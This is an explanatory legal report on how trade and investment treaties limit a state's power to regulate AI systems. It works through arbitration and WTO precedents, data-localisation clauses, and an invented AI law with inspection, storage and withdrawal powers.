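# The Right to Regulate AI under Trade and Investment Treaties

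## What is the right to regulate, and how do treaties limit it?

The right to regulate is a state's power to make rules in the public interest for what happens on its territory. Governments use it when they license medicines, close unsafe mines or set conditions for the sale of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The power comes with statehood, so no treaty has to grant it. But nearly all states have signed trade and investment treaties that commit them to treating foreign goods, services and investors in certain ways. A rule that is valid under domestic law can still breach those commitments.

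AI laws are likely to raise this problem often. People in most countries use AI systems built by foreign companies, so a government that wants to inspect a system, keep its data in the country or take it off the market will usually be regulating a company from a country to which it has made treaty commitments. Few disputes so far have concerned AI itself, so lawyers infer most of what they can say about AI laws from rulings on other goods, services and investments.

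### Two meanings of one phrase

Lawyers use "right to regulate" in two senses. *The interaction between investment treaty obligations and the ‘right to regulate’* (2026) distinguishes them as part of work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income states, to help governments modernise their investment treaties. In the first sense, the right is part of sovereignty, and a state always has it, even when using it breaches a treaty. In the second sense, the right is the capacity to regulate without compensating the foreign investors who lose out, and it covers only legitimate measures for public aims such as health, safety or the environment. The scoping paper warns that neither understanding has a clear legal basis and that the meaning of the phrase remains largely unsettled among scholars and arbitrators.

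Suppose a state bans a pesticide found in drinking water, and a foreign company's factory that makes nothing else closes. The state has the right to regulate in the first sense, because the ban is law and the factory stays shut. Whether it has the right in the second sense is unsettled, because the company may be able to claim the value of its factory from public funds. A minister who insists on the country's right to regulate and a company lawyer who accepts the ban but demands compensation are therefore not contradicting each other.

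Negotiators had encountered both senses by the 1990s. Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo's *Legal Opinion on Right to Regulate on Investment Treaties* (2023) begins its history with a 1974 UN charter, which declared that every state may regulate foreign investment within its jurisdiction. Between 1995 and 1998, OECD members tried and failed to agree on a worldwide investment treaty. Their draft had an article titled "Right to Regulate", which let a state take measures for health, safety or the environment provided that they were consistent with the treaty. This condition removed most of the freedom the article gave. A separate note to the draft protected governments more because it ruled out any new duty to pay for losses from normal regulation in the public interest. The phrase seems to have first entered a signed treaty in 2000, in an agreement between New Zealand and Singapore. As of July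 2023, Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo counted at least 135 treaties and model treaties that use it.

The effect of writing a "right to regulate" into a treaty depends on what the drafters meant by it. Gleason and Titi (2022), in *The Right to Regulate*, point out that a treaty need not mention states' general freedom to regulate, because they have it anyway. For investment law they prefer a narrower definition from Titi's earlier work: an exceptional legal right to depart from investment commitments without owing compensation. Under that definition, a state needs a legal basis for the right, not just a good cause. Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo also warn that if some treaties state the general freedom, readers may conclude that it is missing from every treaty that doesn't. Some scholars would speak instead of a duty to regulate, arguing that a right protects nobody if the government invokes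 it only after an investor has sued.

Compensation is mainly an issue under investment treaties. Under trade treaties, a state that loses a dispute faces pressure to change the law itself, so the kind of treaty matters as much as the meaning of "right to regulate".

### Three kinds of treaty

World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements impose the widest obligations, covering trade in goods and services as well as intellectual property. The WTO's 166 members account for 98% of world trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2026). Only members can bring a claim, so a company that objects to a foreign law has to persuade its own government to take up the case.

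The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure. The complaining government first asks for consultations. If these fail to settle the matter within 60 days, it can request a panel, normally of three people. A panel that finds a breach recommends that the losing state bring its measure into line with the agreement, and the first aim is usually to have the measure withdrawn. A state that cannot comply at once gets a reasonable period to do so, which as a guideline should not exceed 15 months. If it still has not complied, the two sides negotiate compensation, which is voluntary and in practice usually means better market access elsewhere, not cash. If they cannot agree within 20 days, the winner may ask for permission to suspend trade benefits that it owes the loser, up to the level of the harm. It should start in the same sector.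 Where that would not work and the matter is serious enough, it may retaliate under a different agreement, so a dispute about an online service could lead to tariffs on farm goods. The company that complained receives no money from these remedies.

Under the same rules, members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because it has too few judges, so a losing state can keep a ruling from being adopted by appealing it. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that a proposal to start filling the vacancies failed for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026. The proposal had the support of 132 members, but the United States opposed it. Fifty-eight members, with 59.5% of world trade, take part in an interim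 arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between them, according to the European Parliament's *The European Union and the World Trade Organization*. Governments still use the system. They opened 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). But the consequences of losing a WTO case now depend a good deal on who the two parties are.

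Free trade agreements bind smaller groups of states, often only two, and usually go further than the WTO agreements. They are the main source of digital-trade rules, including promises about data flows and source code. On 5 June 2026 the WTO's *Regional Trade Agreements Database* listed 383 such agreements in force and notified to the WTO, plus 67 in force but not notified. Disputes over their trade chapters generally run between governments and follow the WTO pattern, in which the loser changes its law or accepts the suspension of benefits. Many free trade agreements also contain an investment chapter, which may let companies bring their own claims. A few have no binding procedure. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by the UN's trade and development body, puts recent "agreements on reciprocal trade" in that group, which leaves their enforcement to diplomacy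 and economic pressure.

In an investment treaty, two or sometimes more states promise to protect each other's investors, for instance against unfair treatment or uncompensated expropriation. Most of these treaties also provide for investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor can sue the state directly before an international tribunal without its own government's support. An investor that wins usually receives damages, and the disputed law can remain in force.

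By UNCTAD's count, states had concluded 3,369 investment treaties by the end of 2025, of which 2,865 were bilateral investment treaties and 504 were broader economic agreements with investment provisions. At least 2,661 of the treaties were in force. The broader agreements include free trade agreements, so adding these figures to the WTO's would count some agreements twice. Investors had filed 1,463 known claims under the treaties against 137 countries and the European Union, including 56 in 2025. The real number is probably higher, because the parties keep some arbitrations entirely confidential, as UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) explains.

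States win more of these cases than they lose. Of the concluded claims, 38% ended in the state's favour and 29% with money for the investor, while the parties settled another 17%, mostly on secret terms. Investors who win under a treaty get on average about 35% of what they asked for, according to UNCTAD's *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025). Whatever the result, a state spends roughly $5.7 million per case on its lawyers and the tribunal. Some states can still face claims after ending a treaty because they have also consented to arbitration in their own investment statutes. UNCTAD knows of 99 claims that invoked such laws.

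A government that regulates in 2026 can face a claim under a treaty from the 1990s, whatever its current negotiating policy. About 85% of the investment treaties in force date from 2010 or earlier, and treaties from 2010 onwards account for only 4% of all claims in the UNCTAD figures. States have drafted newer treaties more cautiously. Of the agreements signed since 2021, 42% allow only governments to bring disputes, although most of those never promised investors protection. Among the new agreements that do promise it, 15% allow only governments to bring disputes.

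### From obligation to excuse

Lawyers analyze a challenged measure in a fixed order. They ask first whether the treaty contains an obligation that applies to the measure, then whether the state breached it, and, if so, whether another part of the treaty excuses the breach.

Suppose a treaty obliges the state that banned the pesticide to treat foreign producers no worse than domestic ones. The treaty may also contain a carve-out, which is text that removes a sector or a type of measure from an obligation. If pesticides are carved out, the obligation does not apply to the ban, so a tribunal does not consider whether the ban was wise or fair. Some carve-outs are narrower and remove a subject only from arbitration. The state is still bound by the obligation, but investors cannot bring an arbitration claim over it.

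Without a carve-out, the tribunal asks whether the ban treats foreign producers worse. If it treats all producers alike, in law and in practice, there may be no breach. Many recent treaties also clarify what counts as a breach, for example by stating that good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation is not expropriation. A measure that meets such a clarification does not breach the obligation, so the state does not need a defence.

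An exception comes into play at the third question. It excuses a breach when the measure serves a listed aim, such as health or public morals, and meets certain conditions. Security exceptions do the same for a state's essential security interests. The OECD describes exceptions as a safety net for cases where the claimant has already shown a prima facie breach. The state then has to connect its ban to the listed aim and show that it did not use health as a cover for protecting local producers. Under a carve-out, it would only have had to show that the product was a pesticide. A bare statement that the parties "reaffirm their right to regulate" is weaker than either device, because tribunals have tended to use such language to interpret the obligations, not to excuse breaches.

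A state that successfully invokes a general exception may still have to pay compensation. The OECD cites three awards for this view, including *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), which arose from Colombia's ban on mining in its páramo, a high-altitude ecosystem. On this reading, the exception protects the right to regulate in the first sense, because the state may keep the ban, but not in the second, because it may still owe compensation.

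A state's policy space is the range of measures it can adopt without breaching its treaties. Negotiators widen it with carve-outs, clarifications and exceptions, and narrow it by accepting new obligations. Its limits are unclear because nobody can be certain how a tribunal will answer the three questions until it rules.

That uncertainty contributes to regulatory chill, a government's reluctance to regulate because it fears a treaty claim. The term covers two situations. A government may shelve a rule that a treaty forbids, in which case the treaty has worked as intended. Or it may shelve a rule that a tribunal would have upheld, because it wants to avoid several years of litigation and a bill in the millions. Critics of investment arbitration worry most about the second situation, which is hard to document because rules that were never proposed leave few records.

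### An invented AI law

An imaginary state belongs to the WTO. It has also signed two treaties with another country, a free trade agreement with a digital-trade chapter and an investment treaty. A company from that country sells an AI system in the state. The state's parliament passes a law with three operative articles, which are worded the same for domestic and foreign suppliers. In the law, "source code" means the instructions that programmers write, and "trained model" means the file of numerical values that a system acquires in training and that largely determines the system's behavior.

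> **Article 1 (Inspection).** Before a supplier releases an AI system in the country, the regulator may require the supplier to give it access to the system's source code and trained model.
>
> **Article 2 (Storage).** A supplier must store the logs of its users' exchanges with the system on servers in the country.
>
> **Article 3 (Withdrawal).** If the regulator finds that an AI system is unsafe, it may order the supplier to withdraw the system from the market.

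## Can a foreign AI company make a state pay for regulating it?

A foreign AI company can sometimes make a state pay under an investment treaty. The company must own an investment that the treaty protects, show that the state broke a promise it made in the treaty, and defeat any defence the state raises. In the invented AI law, the power to order an unsafe system off the market would give a company the most reason to sue, because a single order could end its business in the country.

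### A protected investment

Investment treaties protect companies that invest in a country, not companies that only sell to it. An AI supplier can train its model at home, rent servers in a third country and reach millions of users in the regulating state over the internet. It may then own nothing there that a treaty protects.

Most treaties define "investment" broadly enough to cover shares, contracts and intellectual property. Some tribunals also require a contribution of money or assets, some risk and a reasonable duration. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, expect software and source code to qualify, though no tribunal has ruled on this. They are less sure about user data, which many legal systems do not treat as property.

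The investment must also be in the territory of the state the company is suing, and tribunals have disagreed about what this requires. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian drug maker had prepared its products to meet American rules but made them in Canada. The tribunal held that it was an exporter and dismissed the claim. In *Société Générale v. Dominican Republic*, a French bank had paid out loans from France, but the tribunal placed the investment in the Dominican Republic because the borrowers and the economic effects were there.

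An AI company with a local subsidiary or data centre would probably pass this test. One with only local users and revenue could cite the French bank's case, but Lightfoot and colleagues warn that a tribunal might see it as a trader. The invented law's storage rule could therefore work against the state, because a supplier that builds servers in the country to comply with Article 2 may acquire the investment it needs to sue over Article 3.

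### Grounds for a claim

AI companies are most likely to claim a breach of fair and equitable treatment, a standard in almost 95% of investment treaties that protects investors from arbitrary, unfair or opaque treatment. Many such claims rest on "legitimate expectations", where the investor relied on an assurance that the state later broke. Tribunals accept that no investor can expect the law to stay the same. They also look at procedure, including whether officials gave reasons and acted openly. If a regulator licensed an AI system and banned it three months later without explanation, the ban would be harder to defend than if the regulator had first published its test results and heard the supplier.

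The treaty's wording affects how demanding the standard is. Some treaties promise fair and equitable treatment without qualification, while others, including the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, tie it to the minimum that customary international law requires. Investors find it harder to prove a breach of that minimum.

A measure is an indirect expropriation only if it causes a lasting loss of most of the investment's value or use. Sri Lanka blocked several social media sites for about a week after the terrorist attacks of April 2019, which was probably too short to qualify. A permanent block might qualify, since a platform without users earns nothing from advertising.

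The third ground is national treatment, a promise to treat foreign investors no less favourably than domestic ones in like circumstances. It covers neutrally worded laws that in practice burden mainly foreign investors. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada*, the tribunal found a breach because Canada had favoured a local competitor for protectionist reasons. An AI company would have to identify a domestic company in a similar position, which may be impossible where nobody else sells a comparable system.

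### Police powers and the Uruguay tobacco case

Under the police powers doctrine, good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation in the public interest is not expropriation, so a state can owe nothing even if its regulation destroys an investment's value. The best-known modern application is *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016).

In 2008 Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single variant, so Philip Morris could no longer sell Marlboro Gold and Marlboro Blue alongside Marlboro Red. The government was concerned that smokers thought some variants were less harmful. In 2009 it raised the size of health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of each pack. Philip Morris companies sued under a 1988 treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, arguing that the rules had expropriated their trademarks and treated them unfairly. They asked for about $22 million.

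The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim on two grounds. The loss was too small, because the brands still appeared on the packs and the company's Uruguayan business as a whole kept enough of its value. The rules were also a valid use of police powers, because they were non-discriminatory, proportionate, and adopted in good faith to protect public health. Although the treaty did not mention police powers, the tribunal read the doctrine into the expropriation clause from customary international law, so states can invoke it under old treaties too.

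On fair treatment, the tribunal held that Uruguay could rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco convention without commissioning its own studies. Philip Morris had received no specific promise that the rules would stay the same, and sellers of a harmful product should expect regulation to tighten. The companies lost on every claim and had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. One of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, dissented in part because he considered the single-variant rule arbitrary.

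The analogy with AI has limits. Decades of research supported Uruguay, but a regulator withdrawing an AI system may have only a few weeks of tests and a disputed forecast of harm. Later tribunals are also free to depart from the award.

### What newer treaties add

States have tried to make this protection more certain by writing it into their treaties. The OECD sorts the resulting clauses into reaffirmations of the right to regulate, clarifications of particular standards, and exceptions.

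In the first paragraph of Article 8.9 of CETA, the 2016 trade agreement between the European Union and Canada, the two sides reaffirm their right to regulate for aims that include public health, safety and consumer protection. More usefully for a government, the second paragraph provides that a change in the law does not breach the treaty's investment protections merely because it hurts an investment or frustrates an investor's expectations of profit.

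Some treaty clauses that reaffirm a state's right to regulate add almost nothing. The OECD points to clauses that let a state take environmental or health measures "otherwise consistent with" the investment chapter. In *Infinito Gold v. Costa Rica* (2021), the tribunal treated such a clause as context for interpretation, not as a defence.

Treaty clarifications change what the investor has to prove. A common one shields good-faith regulation from expropriation claims, sometimes with the qualification "except in rare circumstances". Under the national treatment clarification in the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, whether two investors are in "like circumstances" depends partly on whether the state distinguished between them for a legitimate public purpose. A regulator could use that text to defend treating a powerful foreign model more strictly than a simple domestic one.

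Exceptions seem to offer states more protection, because they apply even after a breach, but *Eco Oro v. Colombia* showed that they may not spare a state from paying compensation. Eco Oro, a Canadian company, lost its gold project to Colombia's ban on mining in the páramo. In 2021 a majority of the tribunal held that the ban was a legitimate use of police powers and so not an expropriation. A different majority found that Colombia had nevertheless treated the company unfairly, in part through its long and inconsistent handling of the páramo's boundaries. Colombia invoked the treaty's environmental exception, but the tribunal held that compensation could still be due. Canada, the other party to the treaty, had argued that the exception ruled out compensation.

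Eco Oro asked for $696 million, but in July 2024 the tribunal awarded it nothing because the company had not proved its loss. Other investors can still cite the tribunal's reading of the exception.

A carve-out avoids these arguments. Under article 29.5 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the CPTPP kept, a government may deny investors access to arbitration over any tobacco control measure. Other governments can still challenge the measure. Negotiators could write a similar clause for AI, but they would have to define an "AI safety measure", which is harder than defining a tobacco product.

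### Technology disputes so far

Lightfoot and colleagues list 14 disputes between technology investors and states, a tiny number compared with all known treaty claims. Most concern cancelled contracts, concessions or criminal investigations, not new regulation. Nine were pending when they compiled the list in early 2026, and none of the other five had ended in an award for the investor. For example, IBM settled with Ecuador for $3.5 million. Uber gave Colombia notice of a dispute in 2019 after an order against its ride-hailing service, but a Colombian court revoked the order a few months later and Uber never filed a claim.

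The three nevertheless predict that claims will rise. Two of them practise at the law firm Cooley, and their report advises investors to plan ahead if they want treaty protection. Firms that represent investors benefit when clients take this risk seriously, so their forecasts deserve some caution. Digital regulation is growing, but technology companies also have good reasons not to sue the government of a large market.

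Governments have often defended technology measures on security grounds. Two tribunals disagreed about that defence in cases over the same cancelled Indian contract. In 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, leased satellite capacity from the commercial arm of India's space agency. The government cancelled the deal in 2011, saying it needed the radio spectrum for defence and other public uses. In *Devas v. India* (2016), brought by Mauritian shareholders, a majority of the tribunal accepted the security defence for 60% of the spectrum and found that India had committed an expropriation with respect to the other 40%. In *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2017), the tribunal rejected the defence completely.

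The wording of the treaties is part of the explanation. India's treaty with Mauritius covered action "directed to" protecting essential security interests, while its treaty with Germany covered restrictions only "to the extent necessary". In 2020 the tribunals ordered India to pay $111 million under the Mauritius treaty and $93 million under the German one, plus interest. Some newer clauses give states more discretion by protecting any measure that a state "considers necessary" for its security.

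Several Chinese companies are contesting security measures. Huawei was reportedly seeking more than $625 million from Sweden for excluding it from 5G networks, and its claim was still pending in early 2026. At that time Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, had only threatened the Netherlands with an $8 billion claim over an emergency order. Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, went to Canada's Federal Court after the government ordered it in June 2025 to close its Canadian business.

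### Coupang and South Korea

The dispute over Coupang is closer to ordinary digital regulation. Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, is listed in New York. In November 2025 it disclosed that a former employee had gained access to customer data. Two months later the American shareholders Greenoaks and Altimeter served their *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026). They held more than $1.5 billion in Coupang shares and alleged unfair treatment, discrimination and expropriation.

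Greenoaks and Altimeter mainly compare the company's treatment with that of SK Telecom, a Korean company. They say SK Telecom was fined $91 million after a cyberattack that affected at least 23 million customers. In the company's case, they say, the former employee kept data from only about 3,000 accounts, yet at least 14 agencies moved against the company and politicians called for penalties that could bankrupt it. Korea's privacy regulator, which counts unauthorised access as a leak, put the number of people affected by the company's breach at about 37.5 million.

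A notice of intent only starts a 90-day waiting period, though some headlines announced that the investors were suing. Asiae reported that three more shareholders gave notice in February. By early December 2026, months after both waiting periods had ended, there was no public report that any of the investors had filed for arbitration.

The regulator imposed two fines on Coupang in June 2026, totalling 624.7 billion won. Of this, 423.6 billion was for the breach and 201.1 billion was mainly for collecting records of users' online activity without permission, according to 구 (2026), in *쿠팡 제재 1조원대⋯"지방 투자·고용 위축 우려*. The breach fine was about $315 million, roughly three and a half times SK Telecom's. The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) reports that the law allows fines of up to 3% of annual sales and that Coupang's sales average about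 36 trillion won a year. The breach fine was therefore about 1.2% of annual sales, well below the maximum.

Coupang challenged the fines in the Korean courts. In November the Seoul Administrative Court refused to suspend the breach fine while the case continues, reasoning that money could compensate for any harm, according to 서울신문's *법원, ‘개인정보 유출’ 쿠팡 4235억원 과징금 집행정지 기각* (2026). The court did suspend the regulator's orders to change the company's practices. A court also suspended the fine over activity records. These interim decisions did not settle whether the fines were lawful.

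The US government put pressure on Korea before a tribunal had ruled. In January the investors had also asked it to investigate Korea under Section 301, a law that permits trade retaliation. They withdrew that petition in March, welcoming the administration's plans for broader Section 301 action and saying that their treaty claim was unaffected (Greenoaks and Altimeter, 2026). In July a committee of the House of Representatives accused Korea of "discriminatory attacks" on American companies (*House committee issues report accusing Korea of 'discriminatory attacks' on Coupang*, The Korea Times, 2026). By September the dispute was complicating talks over Korea's planned $350 billion investment in the United States, according to Lee (2026) in *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks*. The head of Korea's competition authority responded that the agency would enforce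 the law regardless of nationality. For a country in Korea's position, tariffs may be a greater threat than an award of damages.

### Does the threat of arbitration deter regulation?

New Zealand is one of the clearest examples of delay. In 2013 its government said it would introduce plain packaging for cigarettes but would first wait for the legal challenges to Australia's version to be decided. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, after Philip Morris lost its investment claim against Australia. But Australia was also defending its law at the WTO, so investment arbitration cannot explain the whole delay.

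Broader studies disagree about whether investment disputes deter regulation. Moehlecke's *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020) compared tobacco policies across countries and found a limited effect, in which governments held back from measures like those under challenge while the disputes were unresolved. Côté's doctoral thesis *A Chilling Effect?* (2014), which included a survey of Canadian regulators, found no observable evidence of chill in health, safety or environmental rules. By contrast, Van Harten and Scott's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* (2016), which drew on interviews mainly with current and former officials in Ontario, found that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to take account of trade concerns, including investor claims.

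The Canadian findings may be compatible. A scientist drafting a safety rule may never think about arbitration, while a government lawyer who reviews the draft later asks for changes. Statistics on finished regulations would miss many of those changes. But legal vetting also stops rules that really are discriminatory, so showing that officials consider treaties doesn't by itself show that the public loses good rules. Together, the studies indicate that a pending claim can delay similar measures elsewhere, but nobody has shown that treaties suppress regulation in general.

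### Ordering an AI system off the market

Suppose the regulator in the imaginary state finds that a foreign company's AI system gives users workable help with cyberattacks, and orders the system's withdrawal under Article 3. The company has a subsidiary and a data centre in the country, so it probably has a protected investment.

The company's expropriation claim would depend on what else it sells in the country. If its subsidiary also runs a profitable cloud business, a tribunal that followed the Uruguay award would look at the business as a whole and probably find that it kept too much value for the claim to succeed. If the AI system was the subsidiary's only product, the loss might be severe enough to count as expropriation, and the state would have to rely on the police powers doctrine. Preventing cyberattacks is plainly a public purpose, so the dispute would be about proportionality,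 and the company would ask why the regulator had not accepted a software fix or a temporary suspension. Those alternatives would also make it hard for the state to plead necessity under customary international law, which requires that the measure be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

The claim of unfair treatment is more dangerous for the state because Article 3 does not define "unsafe" or give the supplier a right to see the evidence, reply or appeal. The regulator could provide all of this, but the law does not require it to. Equal wording for domestic and foreign suppliers would not defeat a discrimination claim either. If a domestic system failed the same tests and stayed on sale, the company could make the kind of comparison that Coupang's investors have made. It would also cite any minister's promise to drive foreign AI out of the country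 as evidence of discrimination.

Parliament could reduce these risks without giving up the power. It could publish the safety test in advance, require written reasons and a hearing, and let suppliers return to the market once they have fixed the fault. In an emergency the regulator could suspend the system first and hold the hearing within days.

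## Can a state shut out a foreign AI service or keep data at home?

Trade treaties generally let a state order an unsafe foreign AI service off its market, as long as it holds domestic services to the same standard. Many give it less freedom to require that data be stored locally. Unlike investment treaties, trade treaties protect suppliers that have no office or servers in the regulating state, but only the supplier's government can bring a complaint.

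### Which WTO rules apply to AI

An online chatbot is a service, so the main WTO agreement for it is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A car or medical scanner with AI inside is a product, and rules about its design and testing fall under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement).

GATS can apply to any measure that affects trade in services, even indirectly, but Maciel (2026) points out in *Data and Digital Trade Law* that only some of its obligations cover every sector. In every sector, members must publish their rules and treat one member's suppliers no worse than another's. They owe market access and national treatment only in the sectors they have listed in their schedules of commitments. Market access rules out limits such as quotas on the number of suppliers, while national treatment works much as it does in investment treaties. Most schedules date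 from the 1990s, and members still disagree about where newer digital services belong in them. A dispute over a chatbot might therefore begin with whether the state had made any commitment that covers chatbots.

The TBT Agreement applies without such commitments. It forbids product rules that discriminate against imports or restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim such as safety. Similar duties cover conformity assessment, the tests and certificates that show whether a product meets the rules. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, 고 (2026), a South Korean trade official, says this requirement strains an agreement based on the assumption that goods are tangible and unchanging. An AI system can change after its test, and it is often part product and part service.

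Governments can object to each other's draft rules in the WTO's TBT Committee long before any litigation. *From transparency to standards* (Azevedo, 2025) describes the committee as a unique forum for early review of national AI laws. Members also use it to raise concerns about related laws. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) includes a Chinese concern about the EU's proposed cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements. In 2026 China also invoked Article VI of GATS against an EU cybersecurity proposal on "high-risk suppliers", according to Third World Network, an advocacy group. Article VI requires members to administer their general rules on services reasonably, objectively and impartially. Neither proposal was an AI law, but another government could make the same complaint about the invented withdrawal power, because the law doesn't define "unsafe".

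### How the United States lost over online gambling

The closest precedent for banning an online service is the Appellate Body's decision in *US–Gambling* (WTO, *United States*, 2005). Companies in Antigua and Barbuda took bets remotely from Americans, and the country complained that three US federal laws made this illegal.

The United States had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" in its services schedule and written "None" where it could have entered limits on market access. It argued that it had made no commitment on gambling, but the Appellate Body held that it had.

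The market-access rule forbids limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas", and the United States objected that its laws contained no numbers. The Appellate Body answered that the rule covers quantitative limits, whatever their exact form, and that zero is a quantity. Because it found the text somewhat ambiguous, it also consulted guidelines that negotiators had used in 1993, which gave nationality requirements for suppliers as an example of a limit "equivalent to zero quota". It therefore treated a ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, even if the ban stopped only one means of delivery, such as the internet.

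Critics object that this reasoning can turn an even-handed ban into a breach. *A Gambling Paradox*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that a ban that ignores the supplier's origin is not a quota. Irwin and Weiler (2008) observe in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* that a similar measure on goods would have come under the national treatment rule instead.

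The United States then relied on the general exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". It cited money laundering, fraud, and underage and compulsive gambling, and the Appellate Body accepted that these concerns fell within the exception.

The next step was the necessity test. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far the measure restricts trade, and then compares the measure with possible alternatives. It is up to the complaining government to propose an alternative, and the state must then show that it was not reasonably available. An alternative is not reasonably available if it is merely theoretical, would impose prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties, or would give less protection than the state has chosen.

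The panel that first heard the case had faulted the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because talks, whose outcome is uncertain, cannot be compared with a ban. Antigua had offered no other alternative that dealt with the particular risks of remote gambling, such as its speed and anonymity, so the ban passed the test.

The United States failed to meet the exception's last condition, which forbids applying a measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. It said it treated domestic and foreign companies alike, but another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States replied that this civil statute could not have repealed criminal laws by implication. The panel was not persuaded, and the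 Appellate Body upheld its finding.

Antigua had also named American betting companies that prosecutors had left alone. The Appellate Body gave this little weight, reasoning that a handful of cases prove nothing without evidence about the total number of suppliers, the pattern of enforcement and the reasons for not prosecuting.

So the United States lost on a narrow point. It could in principle have kept its ban by clearly applying it to domestic horse-race betting as well.

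### Withdrawing an AI system

Suppose the state has promised full market access for this type of service, and the supplier's government challenges the withdrawal of the AI system that helped with cyberattacks. The gambling ruling then applies only by analogy.

A ban on all AI services from abroad would be a quota of zero. A ban on a whole category, such as companion chatbots, might also be one, because the panel in *US–Gambling* read a commitment as covering every service within the listed sector. An order against a single system is easier to defend because other suppliers can still enter the market, and the state can argue that it is enforcing a quality standard rather than imposing a quota.

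If there is a breach, the state could invoke the public order exception, which requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Attacks on hospitals or banks would probably qualify. The other government might then propose that the supplier instead block dangerous requests or admit only verified users. If the regulator's tests show that users easily get around such safeguards, the state can answer that they would not achieve its chosen level of protection. This necessity test is easier for the state to meet than the customary-law plea of necessity in investment cases.

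Discrimination is the bigger risk. If a comparable domestic system stays on sale because the regulator has not yet tested it, that would be weak evidence of discrimination on its own. A legal exemption for domestic developers would hurt the state's case much more, even if it were in an unrelated statute, as the horse-racing provision was.

### The security exception

Both GATS and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), its counterpart for goods, have a security exception. It covers action that a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but the action must relate to nuclear material or military supplies, or be taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

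WTO panels have decided for themselves whether the last category applies. In 2022 they ruled against the United States twice, over metal tariffs and over origin labels. Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026), in *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, infer that a state must be in armed conflict or on the brink of it. Their paper, published by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, overstates the problem in calling the exception completely ineffective, since Russia used it successfully in 2019 to defend restrictions on Ukrainian transit trade.

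A finding that a chatbot is unsafe would not normally amount to an international emergency. The state would have a better case if a hostile government were using the system for sabotage while relations between the two countries were breaking down. Some free trade agreements give governments more discretion. Starting with the 2003 agreement with Singapore, US agreements let each government decide what its essential security requires, and those with Peru and South Korea require the tribunal to accept the security defence once a government invokes it.

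### Promises about data

No WTO agreement has a specific rule on where companies must store data, but free trade agreements increasingly do. According to Maciel, a University of Lucerne database of 477 agreements contained 74 with provisions on data flows and 44 with rules on data localisation by September 2025. The core promises are similar, but the exceptions differ considerably. The table compares the CPTPP with the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which links China, Japan and other Asia-Pacific countries, and the EU's agreement with New Zealand.

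| Agreement | Data-flow clause | Localisation clause | Public-policy exception | Who judges necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | 14.11 | 14.13 | In both clauses | A panel |
| USMCA | 19.11 | 19.12 | In 19.11 only | A panel |
| RCEP | 12.15 | 12.14 | In both clauses | The regulating state |
| EU–New Zealand | 12.4 | 12.4 | General exceptions, plus one for privacy | A panel, except largely on privacy |

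Under the CPTPP, a state may depart from either promise for a legitimate public policy objective, provided it does not discriminate arbitrarily, disguise a trade restriction or restrict more than the objective requires. USMCA applies similar conditions to data flows. Its localisation ban has no such exception, so a government would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which cover a closed list of aims.

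Under RCEP, the state that adopts a measure decides whether it is necessary, but the conditions on discrimination still apply. Other members cannot dispute a measure that the state considers necessary for its essential security. They also cannot take any dispute about the e-commerce chapter to a panel.

The EU–New Zealand agreement bans specific practices, such as requiring companies to process data on local servers. It also lets each side adopt the privacy safeguards it "deems appropriate", including rules on data transfers. The EU's 2023 deal with Japan is stricter and allows privacy rules only if they still permit transfers under general and objectively worded conditions.

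### The duty to store logs

The invented law's storage duty lets suppliers keep copies of the logs abroad, so it probably complies with a clause that only protects transfers. But Rangel and colleagues argue that most localisation clauses would forbid even Sweden's Accounting Act, which requires a local copy of accounting records and allows others elsewhere. On that reading, the storage duty breaches the localisation clause and is allowed only if an exception covers it.

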